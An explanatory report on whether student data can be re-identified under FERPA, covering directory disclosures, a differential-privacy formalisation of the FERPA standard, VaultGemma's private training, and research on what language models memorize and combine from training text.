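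Schools and states asked for a minimum group size that would always be safe, but the Department declined to set one. Some states had chosen 100, and one commenter complained that this hid a great deal of useful information. The Department mentioned several alternatives, including rounding, merging small categories, capping extreme values, and swapping values between records so that a reader can't be sure which are real. But it said it could not certify any of them in advance, because whether a method works depends on what other data are available.

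### Cumulative risk and the attacker's skill

The Department described the re-identification risk of a release as "cumulative" because it depends on what schools and others have already released, including directories. The proposed rule on GovInfo gives the example of a public directory that lists students' dates and places of birth and a research file that includes the same two fields without names. An unusual combination of date and place can link a student's record in the file to a name in the directory. One commenter said that tracking every earlier release would be too burdensome and asked to consider only releases to the same recipient. The Department refused because different recipients can combine what they hold. The same file may therefore be safe to release one year and unsafe a few years later.

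The U.S. Department of Education was less clear about who might combine the data. One commenter argued that the standard in paragraph (f) was too weak, because people with even modest technical ability could identify students from supposedly anonymous data. The Department replied that the standard describes what people in the school community know, such as the details of a well-publicized incident, and "was not intended to describe the technological or scientific skill level" of someone who could identify students.

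This reply is in tension with the Department's warnings about cumulative risk. The Department defines a reasonable person as an average one, and the average person at a school doesn't merge test results with a commercial database. The warnings are about exactly that kind of merging. The Department agreed that student data may be at greater risk than other data, partly because computers make it increasingly easy to manipulate directories, commercial databases and detailed reports.

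A registrar could therefore reach two answers about Dana's row. No rower or teacher is likely to recognize Dana while scrolling through thousands of rows, so the row might pass. But someone who filtered the file and checked it against the rowing roster could name Dana in a minute. The stricter answer seems better supported, because section 99.31(b)(1) requires schools to consider other available information, and the Department wrote it partly to deal with multiple releases. However, the Department never says how skilled an attacker schools should plan for. Any mathematical version of the standard has to specify that skill level, and the choice matters more now that language models can do some of this matching from ordinary prose.

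### How few facts are enough

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) gives the best-known estimate of how often combined facts identify a person. It used summary data from the 1990 census to estimate that 87 percent of Americans were probably the only person with their combination of sex, date of birth and five-digit ZIP code. The figure was 53 percent with the town in place of the ZIP code, and 18 percent with the county. A commenter cited the 87 percent figure to the Department in 2008 and pointed out that student directories can contain both addresses and birth dates.

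Sweeney's estimate is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, got 63 percent from the 2000 census and 61 percent from the 1990 census, which Sweeney used. Golle could not fully explain the gap between his figures and Sweeney's, but suspected that the coarser 1990 ZIP code data contributed.

Sweeney's counting rule may be another reason. For each ZIP code and age group, Sweeney compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of sex and birth date. Ages 19 to 24 have 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 combinations. Sweeney counted all residents of those ages as unique if a ZIP code had 4,380 or fewer of them, and none if it had more. But some people share a sex and birth date even when there are more combinations than residents. If 4,000 people fall at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 40 percent have a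 combination that no one else shares.

Hayes (2014) uses round numbers to show how quickly a few fields narrow down who a person could be, assuming 300 million Americans spread evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes, two sexes and 100 years of birth dates. The middle column of the table below gives the number of people left after dividing by the number of possible values of each new field, and the last column gives Golle's estimates from the real population.

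| Fact added | Average number of people who match | Share of Americans who are unique, according to Golle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300,000,000 | |
| ZIP code | 10,000 | |
| Sex | 5,000 | |
| Year of birth | 50 | 0.2% |
| Month of birth | About 4 | 4.2% |
| Day of birth | About 0.14 | 63.3% |

An average below one means that most combinations belong to nobody. Someone who has a given combination is therefore probably the only person with it, and under Hayes's assumptions the chance is 87 percent. The match with Sweeney's figure is a coincidence, because real people are not spread evenly. Golle found that the typical American under 50 shares a ZIP code, sex and birth year with about 200 people rather than 50, which makes shared birthdays more likely.

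College students are unusually hard to single out this way when the ZIP code is their campus's. Golle found that anonymity rises sharply around age 20 because so many people that age live in university towns. A 19-year-old woman in one ZIP code in College Station, Texas, shared her age, sex and ZIP code with 3,744 others. But the voting study's file can contain a student's home ZIP code, which separates Dana from almost everyone else on campus.

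A college also has a small population. Suppose that Dana's university has 20,000 students, that one in 50 majors in chemistry, and that one in 500 comes from Fairbanks. Of the 400 chemistry majors, an average of 0.8 would come from Fairbanks. If the file also shows which of four class years each student is in, the average falls to 0.2. Dana would then have about an 82 percent chance of being the only match, even if the file had no birth dates. These figures are invented, and they assume that students from Fairbanks choose majors in the same proportions as everyone else. But they show why a major and a hometown can be as revealing on a campus as a full birth date is in the whole country.

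### Named lists and school directories

A unique row identifies someone only when an observer can match it to a name. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20. The list gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex, and the last three fields also appeared in hospital data that had no names. According to Hayes, Sweeney used voter rolls in 1997 to find the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, who confirmed that they were his.

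Hayes cites a critique by Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University, who pointed out that voter rolls are far from complete and that nobody can prove a match is unique without a complete register of the population. Sweeney's later work with the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA data, gives a more realistic success rate. Schneier (2013) reports in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* that Sweeney's team named 241 of the 579 volunteers who had listed their ZIP code, birth date and sex, or 42 percent. The project confirmed 97 percent of those names, allowing for nicknames. By Hayes's account, voter lists produced 130 of the matches. The 42 percent is well below Golle's 63 percent, which is expected if many people are unique but missing from the available lists.

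For students, schools publish or hand out many of the lists. Radway, Quintanilla and colleagues (2024), in *An Investigation of US Universities' Implementation of FERPA Student Directory Policies*, examined 100 top-ranked universities and found published definitions of directory information at 97 of them. The definitions show what each university may give to someone who asks:

| Field | Universities that may release it on request |
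|---|---|
| Major | 95 |
| Name | 94 |
| Participation in sports | 88 |
| Email address | 84 |
| Address | 76 |
| Photograph or video | 54 |
| Date of birth | 47 |
| Place of birth | 39 |

Much less was online, where only 46 universities had a directory that outsiders could at least partly read. These directories usually gave a name and an email address. Sex is not on the list, as the Department advises, but a first name or a photograph often suggests it. About half of these universities could therefore supply most of Sweeney's combination, together with the name.

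A university's definition of directory information shows only what it may release, so the researchers also sent public-records requests to the public universities in the sample. Six sent records of who had received directory information in the previous six months. Three had given it to advertising or marketing firms, and the data broker LexisNexis appeared in the records of three. Six replies are too few to estimate how common this is, and less selective colleges may behave differently. None of the 25 lower-ranked universities that Radway and colleagues checked had a public directory.

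Opting out would reduce this supply, but universities mostly give students reasons not to. The researchers found that 52 universities warned of at least one drawback, such as a student's name being missing from the commencement program, and only one gave a reason to opt out. At 40 universities, students could only block the sharing of all their information or none of it.

Schools for younger students also publish a lot of student information. *Without Consent* (Dixon, 2020), a survey by the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research and advocacy group, covered more than 5,000 primary and secondary schools and 102 colleges. The items that schools had designated as directory information included exact birth dates, parents' home addresses, social media handles and the language a student speaks at home. Some schools had designated gender, against the Department's advice. Some gave families only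 ten days to opt out, and 39 percent of the primary and secondary schools studied had posted an opt-out form online.

Leah Figueroa, a data analyst at a Texas community college, tested how easily a stranger could get such lists. In 2017 she emailed ten colleges and universities asking for "a listing of student directory information". According to a policy brief by Amelia Vance, quoted in Dissent's *Protecting Privacy of School Directory Information* (2018), three told her to file a public-records request and two sent links to their directories. Another sent the records of 22,006 students after she paid $50, without requiring her to say who she was or why she wanted them.

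Naked Security's *Are you a student?* (2017) adds that the file arrived by unencrypted email and included the names and addresses of international students' parents. Parents' names are not among the regulations' examples of directory information. Readers objected that a handful of requests is weak evidence about colleges in general. That is fair, but Figueroa estimated that her college gave out about 90,000 student records a year.

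Anyone with a student's password can read some directories that are closed to outsiders. *University Privacy*, a conference talk listed on InfoconDB, described two public universities in Illinois with more than 60,000 students between them. With one student's login, the speakers found the major, email address, phone number and home address of almost every student. University officials were not very troubled and cited FERPA.

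A university deciding whether Dana's row is safe to release is supposed to consider earlier releases like these. But it may have no record of them, and the Department conceded in 2008 that a school may not know whether an earlier release is now available to everyone, a few recipients or nobody.

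## FERPA's standard as a mathematical definition

The Department of Education never specified how skilled an attacker a school must plan for, or how sure an attacker may become about a student. In *Bridging the Gap Between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy*, Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues (2018) almost always chose the stricter reading on such points. They turned FERPA's standard for de-identified data into a game between an attacker and a data holder, and proved that a data holder who uses differential privacy always meets the standard. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a result changes little when one person's data is added or removed.

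FERPA forbids a school to publish a student's Social Security number, but the regulations don't specify whether it may publish three or five of the nine digits. Official readings also conflict. The Department's 2008 notice includes teachers and coaches among the people who might recognize a student, but a later document from a Department contractor leaves them out. Nissim and colleagues did not have to decide which reading is correct, because a release that is safe under the strictest reading is also safe under the others.

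### The game

Cryptographers often test a system by imagining an attacker who sees its output and tries to guess a secret. Nissim and colleagues took their attacker from paragraph (f), which refers to a reasonable person in the school community, and then removed every limit on skill, computing power and motive. With Dana as the target, the game runs like this:

1. The attacker writes the school's directory. Schools differ in what they designate, so the attacker chooses both the public fields and their contents, and starts out knowing all potential directory information.
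2. For every student, the attacker states beliefs about the private facts as probabilities, such as a 30 percent chance that Dana receives financial aid.
3. The attacker names Dana as the target and picks something to learn about Dana's private facts. It can be partial, such as whether Dana passed an exam, without the exact score.
4. A referee draws each student's actual private facts at random, using the attacker's probabilities, and adds them to the directory to make a database.
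5. The school runs its computation on the database and shows the attacker the result.
6. The attacker guesses, and wins if the guess is right.

Step 4 means the attacker's beliefs are always accurate, which looks odd. Nissim and colleagues defend it with the example of an attacker who wrongly thinks each student has a 99 percent chance of failing an exam, when 97 percent of the class passed. Any honest report of the pass rate would greatly improve this attacker's guesses. If that counted as a breach, the school couldn't publish any useful statistics.

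An attacker can win the game without a breach, because some guesses succeed anyway. If 80 percent of a school's students have a learning disability, an attacker who guesses that Dana has one will be right 80 percent of the time even if the school publishes nothing. The definition therefore compares the game with an ideal world, in which the attacker has the same directory, beliefs and target but never sees the result. If the attacker wins there with probability p, a breach occurs when seeing the result raises that probability above p × (1 + ε), where ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss parameter. With ε at 0.01, a 50 percent chance may rise to at most 50.5 percent.

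The limit is set by multiplying the attacker's chance of a correct guess, because adding a fixed amount would not protect rare facts. Suppose one student in 10,000 has some condition. Adding 0.01 to the attacker's chance would make a correct guess about a hundred times as likely, while multiplying it by 1.01 would raise it by only 1%.

The definition allows the attacker to be certain about some students and unsure about others, so the attacker can also be a student. Under the definition, a table causes a breach if it lets a student use her own record to work out a classmate's by elimination. This settles whose private knowledge counts, which the Department's examples left unclear.

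In this version, the attacker chooses Dana in advance, as a reporter investigating one athlete would. A data broker would be happy to learn about any student, so Nissim and colleagues also describe an untargeted game, in which the attacker sees the result before choosing a student. This test is harder for a computation to pass. If a district published the full record of one student chosen at random from 10,000, an attacker who had chosen Dana would almost always learn nothing, but an untargeted attacker would win every time. In another version, the attacker sees the results of several computations before guessing, which corresponds to FERPA's phrase "single or multiple releases".

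The attacker wins only by guessing a private fact, such as by linking Dana's name to Dana's aid status. Combining Dana's photograph, address and practice times doesn't count as a win, because the attacker had all three from the start. The game therefore has the same gap as the regulations when the combined data consists only of directory information.

### Differential privacy and the proof

Differential privacy itself makes no distinction between directory and private facts. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation*, give the standard definition. Two datasets, S and S′, are neighbors if they differ in one record. A randomized computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbors and every set F of possible results,

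Pr[A(S) ∈ F] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ F] + δ

The number e is about 2.718, so for small ε the factor e^ε is close to the 1 + ε in the game. The δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which is zero in the strictest form. A school could satisfy this form by adding random noise to a count before publishing it. One student changes the number of disciplinary cases by at most one, so noise of about 1/ε is enough to hide whether any given student is in the data. With ε at 0.1, the published count would typically be off by about ten.

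The proof that such computations meet the FERPA definition uses an intermediate game, in which the computation runs on every student's row except Dana's and the attacker sees the result. The referee drew each student's facts independently, so this result contains nothing about Dana's private facts, and the attacker does no better than in the ideal world. Putting Dana's row back changes the database by one record, which makes any result, and therefore a winning guess, at most e^ε times as likely. The attacker's chance of winning the real game is therefore at most e^ε times the chance in the ideal world. According to Nissim and colleagues, similar arguments cover the untargeted game and the one with several releases.

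The proof fails without independence. If Dana has an identical twin at the same school, the twin's row may reveal Dana's learning disability even after the referee deletes Dana's. Nissim and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and think the model could be modified to cover small groups such as families, but no useful guarantee is possible against an attacker who knows arbitrary connections between students.

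### Ten releases and ten records

Suppose an attacker thinks Dana is equally likely to have earned any of ten marks on a quiz, so a guess has a 10 percent chance of being right. The school then publishes one statistic with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0. The attacker's chance of guessing correctly rises to at most 10% × e^0.1, or about 11.1 percent.

If the school publishes ten such statistics, each with fresh noise, the ten factors of e^0.1 multiply to e^1, or about 2.72, so the limit rises to 27.2 percent. The privacy losses add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1. To keep the total at 0.1, the school could allow only 0.01 for each release, which for a count means ten times as much noise. The total quantifies the risk that the Department called cumulative, and it holds even if different recipients pool their data. But it covers only differentially private releases, so it leaves out what an attacker learns from a directory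 the school has already published in full.

The same arithmetic applies when one person appears in many records. The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, so removing ten of Dana's records takes ten steps, each with its own factor of e^ε. With ε at 0.1, ten records again give e^1 and a limit of 27.2 percent. A hundred records give e^10, or about 22,000, which puts the limit far above 100 percent, so it provides no protection. This problem doesn't arise in the FERPA game, where each student has exactly one row, but web text isn't organized into one row per person.

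### Training a model with clipping and noise

A trained model is also the result of a computation, so its training can be differentially private. Ordinary training adjusts the weights one batch of examples at a time, and the change that a single example calls for is known as its gradient. The usual private method adds three things:

- The program picks each batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of inclusion.
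- It clips each gradient, shrinking any that exceeds a fixed size, so that no example can move the weights by more than a set amount.
- It adds random noise, scaled to the clipping limit, to the sum of the gradients before updating the weights.

An accounting program then adds up the privacy loss over all the updates. The model can still learn patterns shared by thousands of examples, because those examples' gradients push the weights in the same direction, but the noise mostly hides details found in only one example.

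VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, is the strongest public example of a language model trained this way from the start. It has 1 billion parameters, or weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, gives its guarantee as ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences. The noise in each update was about 0.61 times the clipping limit, smaller than the largest change that one sequence could make. Much of the remaining protection comes from how rarely each sequence was selected. The corpus of 13 trillion tokens would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so any given sequence went into roughly one batch in 25,000.

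Nobody seems to have publicly released a larger model pre-trained with differential privacy since VaultGemma. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for private training, mentions internal work on models with several billion parameters, but only for fine-tuning, the later stage of training on selected data. That paper and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) both still use VaultGemma as their example of private pre-training. Private fine-tuning protects web text much less because, as Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues point out, it does not erase anything the model memorized in pre-training.

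The loss in capability is large. The first three rows of the table below come from the technical report, and the last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026). Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues asked each model to write Wikipedia articles and used another model to check the claims against the real articles.

| Test (percent) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
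|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) say it is about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier. The science result is worse than that comparison suggests, because VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles, while GPT-2 predates them. Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model tends to make false statements about what it failed to learn rather than leave it out, so a question about Dana might get a confident wrong answer.

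Even this guarantee is loose by the standard of the FERPA game. Nissim and colleagues left ε unset, but they required a factor close to one, and their examples use 1.01 and 1.1. VaultGemma's ε of 2 allows a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. Leaving δ aside, an attacker with a 10 percent chance of guessing something about Dana could in theory reach 74 percent from a single sequence. Real attacks would probably be much less successful, but the proof depends on this upper limit.

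### One person in hundreds of sequences

VaultGemma's guarantee also protects individual sequences, not people or even whole documents. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate unit. The table uses the standard rule for groups of records to show how the guarantee weakens as the number of sequences about Dana increases. Under that rule, δ also grows.

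| Sequences about Dana | Total ε | Factor e^ε | Total δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.0000000001 |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million | 0.008 |
| 13 | 26 | 196 billion | More than 1 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so at 13 sequences the rule guarantees nothing. A more careful calculation could keep δ small, but ε would probably still grow roughly in proportion to the number of sequences, and an ε of 26 gives no practical protection. A college rower could easily appear in hundreds of sequences from rosters, race results, honor rolls and local news.

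If Dana's birthplace appears in only one sequence, the guarantee for that sequence still applies, however often Dana appears elsewhere. A mosaic made entirely of facts that each appear once is therefore fairly well protected, as long as the other sequences don't imply them. But directory facts tend to repeat. A team posts a roster every season, and each race report gives the rower's name and college again. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact found in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences support.

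A test by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, supports this. Google had detected no memorization when it tested VaultGemma on a random sample of training text. But on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection, VaultGemma completed 7.6 percent word for word, compared with 10.9 percent for the non-private Gemma 2 2B. It is not clear how many times a passage must be repeated before a differentially private model memorizes it. Ramesh and colleagues trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, and with ε at 13 or below it learned none of them, even those it saw 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. VaultGemma's far larger batches, which make the noise relatively smaller, probably explain some of the difference.

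### Protection for a whole person

The obvious remedy is user-level differential privacy, in which neighboring datasets differ in everything one person contributed, so the guarantee covers all of Dana's records together. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) observed in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* that most evaluations of language models used the single text record as the unit instead. That choice is still common. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantee "protects one prompt, not one person".

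Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, describe two ways to protect all of a user's examples during training. Both start by capping the number of examples each user contributes. Developers can then either sample single examples and add enough noise to cover a user's whole share, or sample users and include all of their remaining examples. A higher cap keeps more data but requires more noise. For the first method, setting the cap at the median number of examples per user worked well. They also proved that privacy loss grows almost in proportion to the cap, whereas earlier calculations had it growing exponentially. With these improvements, a model with 350 million parameters performed better after private fine-tuning than before it. But protecting whole users requires much more noise than protecting single examples, and the problem gets worse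 as models grow.

Those experiments used data that was already divided among users. Web text is not, and the person who wrote a passage is often not the person it describes. Grouping articles by author would protect the reporter who covers Dana's races, but not Dana. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to making private synthetic data, discusses the same problem for emails, which a developer can assign to the sender alone or to everyone involved. Assigning each passage to everyone it describes would fit Dana's case better, but a roster of forty students would then count toward the cap of every student on it.

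The developer would also have to find the passages, but many people share a name and some passages give none, such as one about a chemistry major from Fairbanks who rows. To count that passage toward Dana's total, the developer would have to re-identify Dana, which is what the protection is meant to prevent. A cap would also remove most of what the corpus contains about public figures, whom users may have good reason to ask about. Sinha and McKenna accept that user-level protection is better where data map clearly to users, but consider the sequence the natural unit for VaultGemma's mixture of sources.

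### Strictness and general patterns

In *Privacy Law & DP*, lecture slides for a Harvard course, Honaker, Nanayakkara and Vadhan (2025) present the FERPA game as a sufficient condition for legality that is probably stricter than the law. Passing is therefore strong evidence of compliance, but failing shows very little about whether a release breaks the law. Suppose a university publishes the exact number of its students who receive financial aid. The attacker in the game may be certain about every student except Dana, and could find Dana's status by subtraction. The exact total therefore fails the definition however large the university is, though few readers of FERPA would call it a disclosure about Dana. If a developer applied the same standard to training data, almost every existing language model would fail, including many that harm no one.

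The game isn't the strictest possible reading of FERPA either. Nissim and colleagues assumed that students are independent and did not fully model paragraph (g), which covers requests aimed at a known student. They also left the choice of ε to a future process that would weigh privacy against accuracy.

Another objection is that differential privacy permits harmful inferences from general patterns. In an example from the article, a study finds that people who drink red wine have a higher risk of a liver disease. Alice knows that John drinks a lot of red wine, so she concludes that he is at risk. She could conclude this even if the study was differentially private and John took no part in it. Nissim and colleagues don't count this as a breach, since Alice would have learned the same thing without John's data. Such inferences are hard to prevent, because a rule against them would also forbid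 most useful research.

For a language model, though, the exemption is very wide. A privately trained model could learn from other people's text how a student's college, sport and home town relate to family income, and apply that to Dana. A user could also paste Dana's roster entry, address and practice times into a prompt and ask when Dana is likely to be alone. The guarantee limits only what the model learns from particular training sequences, and neither inference requires a training sequence about Dana.

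## What models retain and combine from training text

Almost all large language models lack VaultGemma's guarantee, so the only way to find out what one retains about Dana is to test it. Three abilities matter when each record looks harmless on its own. A model may reproduce a passage from its training data, memorize a passage by seeing slightly different copies of it, or join facts from separate documents. There is strong evidence for reproduction but much less for joining facts, the ability closest to the mosaic effect.

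### Reproducing a single passage

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, set out the definition that most later tests use. A string is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly when given the text that preceded it in the training data. The model must always choose the most probable next token. For example, someone's phone number in the training data is extractable if the opening words of the sentence containing it are enough for the model to produce the number.

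"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" reports tests of GPT-Neo, a family of open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile, the dataset used to train them. Each model had to produce the last 50 tokens of a passage, or about 25 words. A model with ten times as many parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages. Models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the data, but they did so steadily more often as the number of copies increased. Longer prompts also raised the rate, with the largest model completing 33 percent of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65 percent after 450.

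These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues estimated that a 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1 percent of the Pile as a whole. To check whether larger models were simply better at predicting text, they also tested GPT-2, which had trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the sample, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent, so most of GPT-Neo's completions came from memorization.

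Newer models show much the same pattern. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that memorization still rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of model size across several model families, including the recent OLMo 3. However, more capable models did not always memorize a larger share of their training data. Models are also still much more likely to memorize repeated text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), the open model Comma correctly continued 0.9 percent of the passages that occurred once in its training data and 48.5 percent of those that occurred at least ten times, though the second group had only 26 passages.

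*Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) reports that larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a sentence, and that large ones can do it after a single exposure. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained pairs of models that were identical except that one also saw inserted texts, including invented biographies with names, birthdays and nationalities. They repeated each text up to 256 times. For the same number of copies, memorization was weaker in the larger corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. Since developers tend to enlarge models and corpora together, it is hard to predict from these results whether the next model will remember more or less about Dana.

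Commercial models also memorize training text and can recite it despite safeguards meant to prevent that. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long passages of copyrighted books from all four production models they tested, although most attempts yielded a tenth of a book or less. Famous books are an extreme case because copies and quotations of them are all over the web, and a team roster is much more like an obscure book. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that memorization varied widely from book to book, even within one model.

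### Telling memory from a good guess

A model that correctly completes "Dana, a chemistry major from" may have memorized the roster or guessed a common hometown. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing how often a model correctly completes training text and similar text that it cannot have seen. The researchers gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period and 5,000 from the following year. When the model had to supply the next 10 tokens, it matched 7.54 percent of the training passages, but the comparison passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84 percent. Prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization. With 50 tokens to supply, the rates were 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent, so a match was much stronger evidence of memorization.

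The standard 50-token test is reliable, but it could miss a model that remembers Dana's hometown and nothing else on the page, because a hometown or a birth date is only a few tokens long. A shorter test would catch the hometown but would also count many guesses. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) examined four-token names that seemed extractable and attributed as many as 90 percent of them to general predictability. Whether the model remembered or guessed matters when deciding if the roster caused a disclosure, but it matters less to Dana, who is equally exposed by a correct guess if the user believes it.

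Cooper and colleagues also distinguish text that a model has memorized from text that anyone could realistically extract. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. By their comparison with a later book by the same author, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For some passages, p was so small that producing them would take several times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. An audit that counts all memorized text will therefore overstate what users can obtain.

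The same comparison is relevant to a dispute about text deleted from training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* describes an experiment in which researchers removed passages from a corpus and trained the model again. The new model could still complete some of them, mostly simple patterns and templates. One interpretation is that verbatim output is poor evidence of memorization. Cooper and colleagues object that near-copies of the deleted passages probably stayed in the corpus, so the model had still been exposed to their content. The disagreement is partly about what counts as training on a passage, and it depends on how much a model can learn from inexact copies.

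### Memory built from near-copies

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies of a passage count compared with exact copies. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens and flipped a coin to decide which ones to add to the training data. They added each chosen passage together with altered versions of it, the near-copies. They further trained four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on this data, then tested how easily they could tell the added passages from those left out. Next, they found how many exact copies would have made the passages equally easy to detect. Dividing that number by the number of near-copies gives the weight of one near-copy, where 1 means it counts as much as an exact copy and 0 means it has no effect.

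| Change to the 100-token passage | Weight of one near-copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One random token inserted between every 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between every 20 | 0.70 |
| Chunks shuffled so that 10 percent of token pairs change order | About 0.53 |
| Whole passage paraphrased by another model | 0.13 to 0.34 |

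Suppose the rowing team posts a biography of Dana every season and rewrites about a tenth of it each time. If each revised version counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, four seasons amount to roughly 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8 exact copies. A program looking for exact repeats of the whole biography would find four different texts.

Shared wording matters more than shared meaning. Replacing ten tokens with plausible alternatives gave a weight of 0.65, and random replacements still gave 0.54. Paraphrases kept the meaning but had less effect than versions with 15 random replacements, which were partly nonsense. Paraphrases that reused more of the original phrases had more weight. Shilov and colleagues tested small models that had already finished their main training, and they caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning.

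Mosaic memory differs from the mosaic effect, despite the similar names. In mosaic memory, the model pieces together one passage from versions of that passage. The experiment didn't require it to connect Dana's sport in one document with Dana's address in another. The weights also apply to a whole passage, not to its most revealing words. A roster repeats one template for every rower, so most near-copies of Dana's line are about other people. Those lines would probably help a model learn the template, but they don't contain Dana's hometown.

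### Joining facts from separate documents

*Connecting the Dots* by Treutlein and colleagues (2024) is the clearest demonstration that models can combine information from separate training documents. They fine-tuned a language model on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unknown one, identified only by a code. No document named the unknown city or contained enough information to locate it. Afterward, the model could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, such as what people there eat, without seeing the distances in the prompt or writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased.

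This resembles the mosaic effect much more closely, because each distance is harmless alone and the fact they reveal together appears nowhere in the data. A developer who deleted every mention of Fairbanks from documents about Dana might still leave clues such as flight times, local race results and remarks about the winter dark. But the inference was easier in the experiment than it would be from web text, because the training set was devoted to one hidden fact and every document used the same label for the city. Treutlein and colleagues also found that models made such inferences unreliably, especially when the models were smaller or the hidden structure was complicated.

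Another way to combine facts is to follow a chain from one to the next. Suppose one page names Dana as the winner of a college prize and another says that Dana took medical leave. To answer whether the prizewinner took medical leave, a model has to connect the prize to Dana and Dana to the leave. In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans trained models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts like these. When the two facts came from separate documents and the model had to answer immediately, it did no better than chance. It succeeded if it could write out the intermediate step, or if the two facts had appeared together in training. A later version of the paper added that models could combine an invented fact with one they had already learned in ordinary training.

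Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out the steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*, Greenblatt (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60 percent of two-step questions and about a third of three-step questions this way. The questions concerned well-known facts that appear many times in training text, such as the age at which a famous person died, so the result does not show that a model can do the same with two obscure pages about a student.

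That remaining weakness protects Dana very little in practice. Current models routinely write out their reasoning before they answer. A user can also ask who won the prize and then ask about Dana by name, so that each question needs only one retained fact. Someone assembling a profile is more likely to fail because the model hasn't retained both facts. Retention depends on the model's size and how often the training text repeats each fact.

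There is less evidence about real or realistic personal data. Wei and colleagues included conversations between invented characters, under random usernames, in their corpus because even small models in their early experiments had indirectly revealed the characters' traits after training on chat histories. The conversations hint at a character's life but contain no profile that the model could reproduce. This inference is modest because the hints about each character appear close together, but it shows that models can infer facts about invented people as well as about cities and coins.

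### When one person's data exposes another's

What a model reveals about Dana can also depend on other people's records. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar and colleagues (2025) found that adding some people's details to the training data could increase memorization of other people's details by as much as 7.5 times. Training on similar-looking details could also lead the model to reproduce details it had seen earlier but not reproduced before. Removing some details led the model to memorize others that it had not memorized before. If a developer deletes one student's record on request, a classmate's record might therefore become easier to extract.

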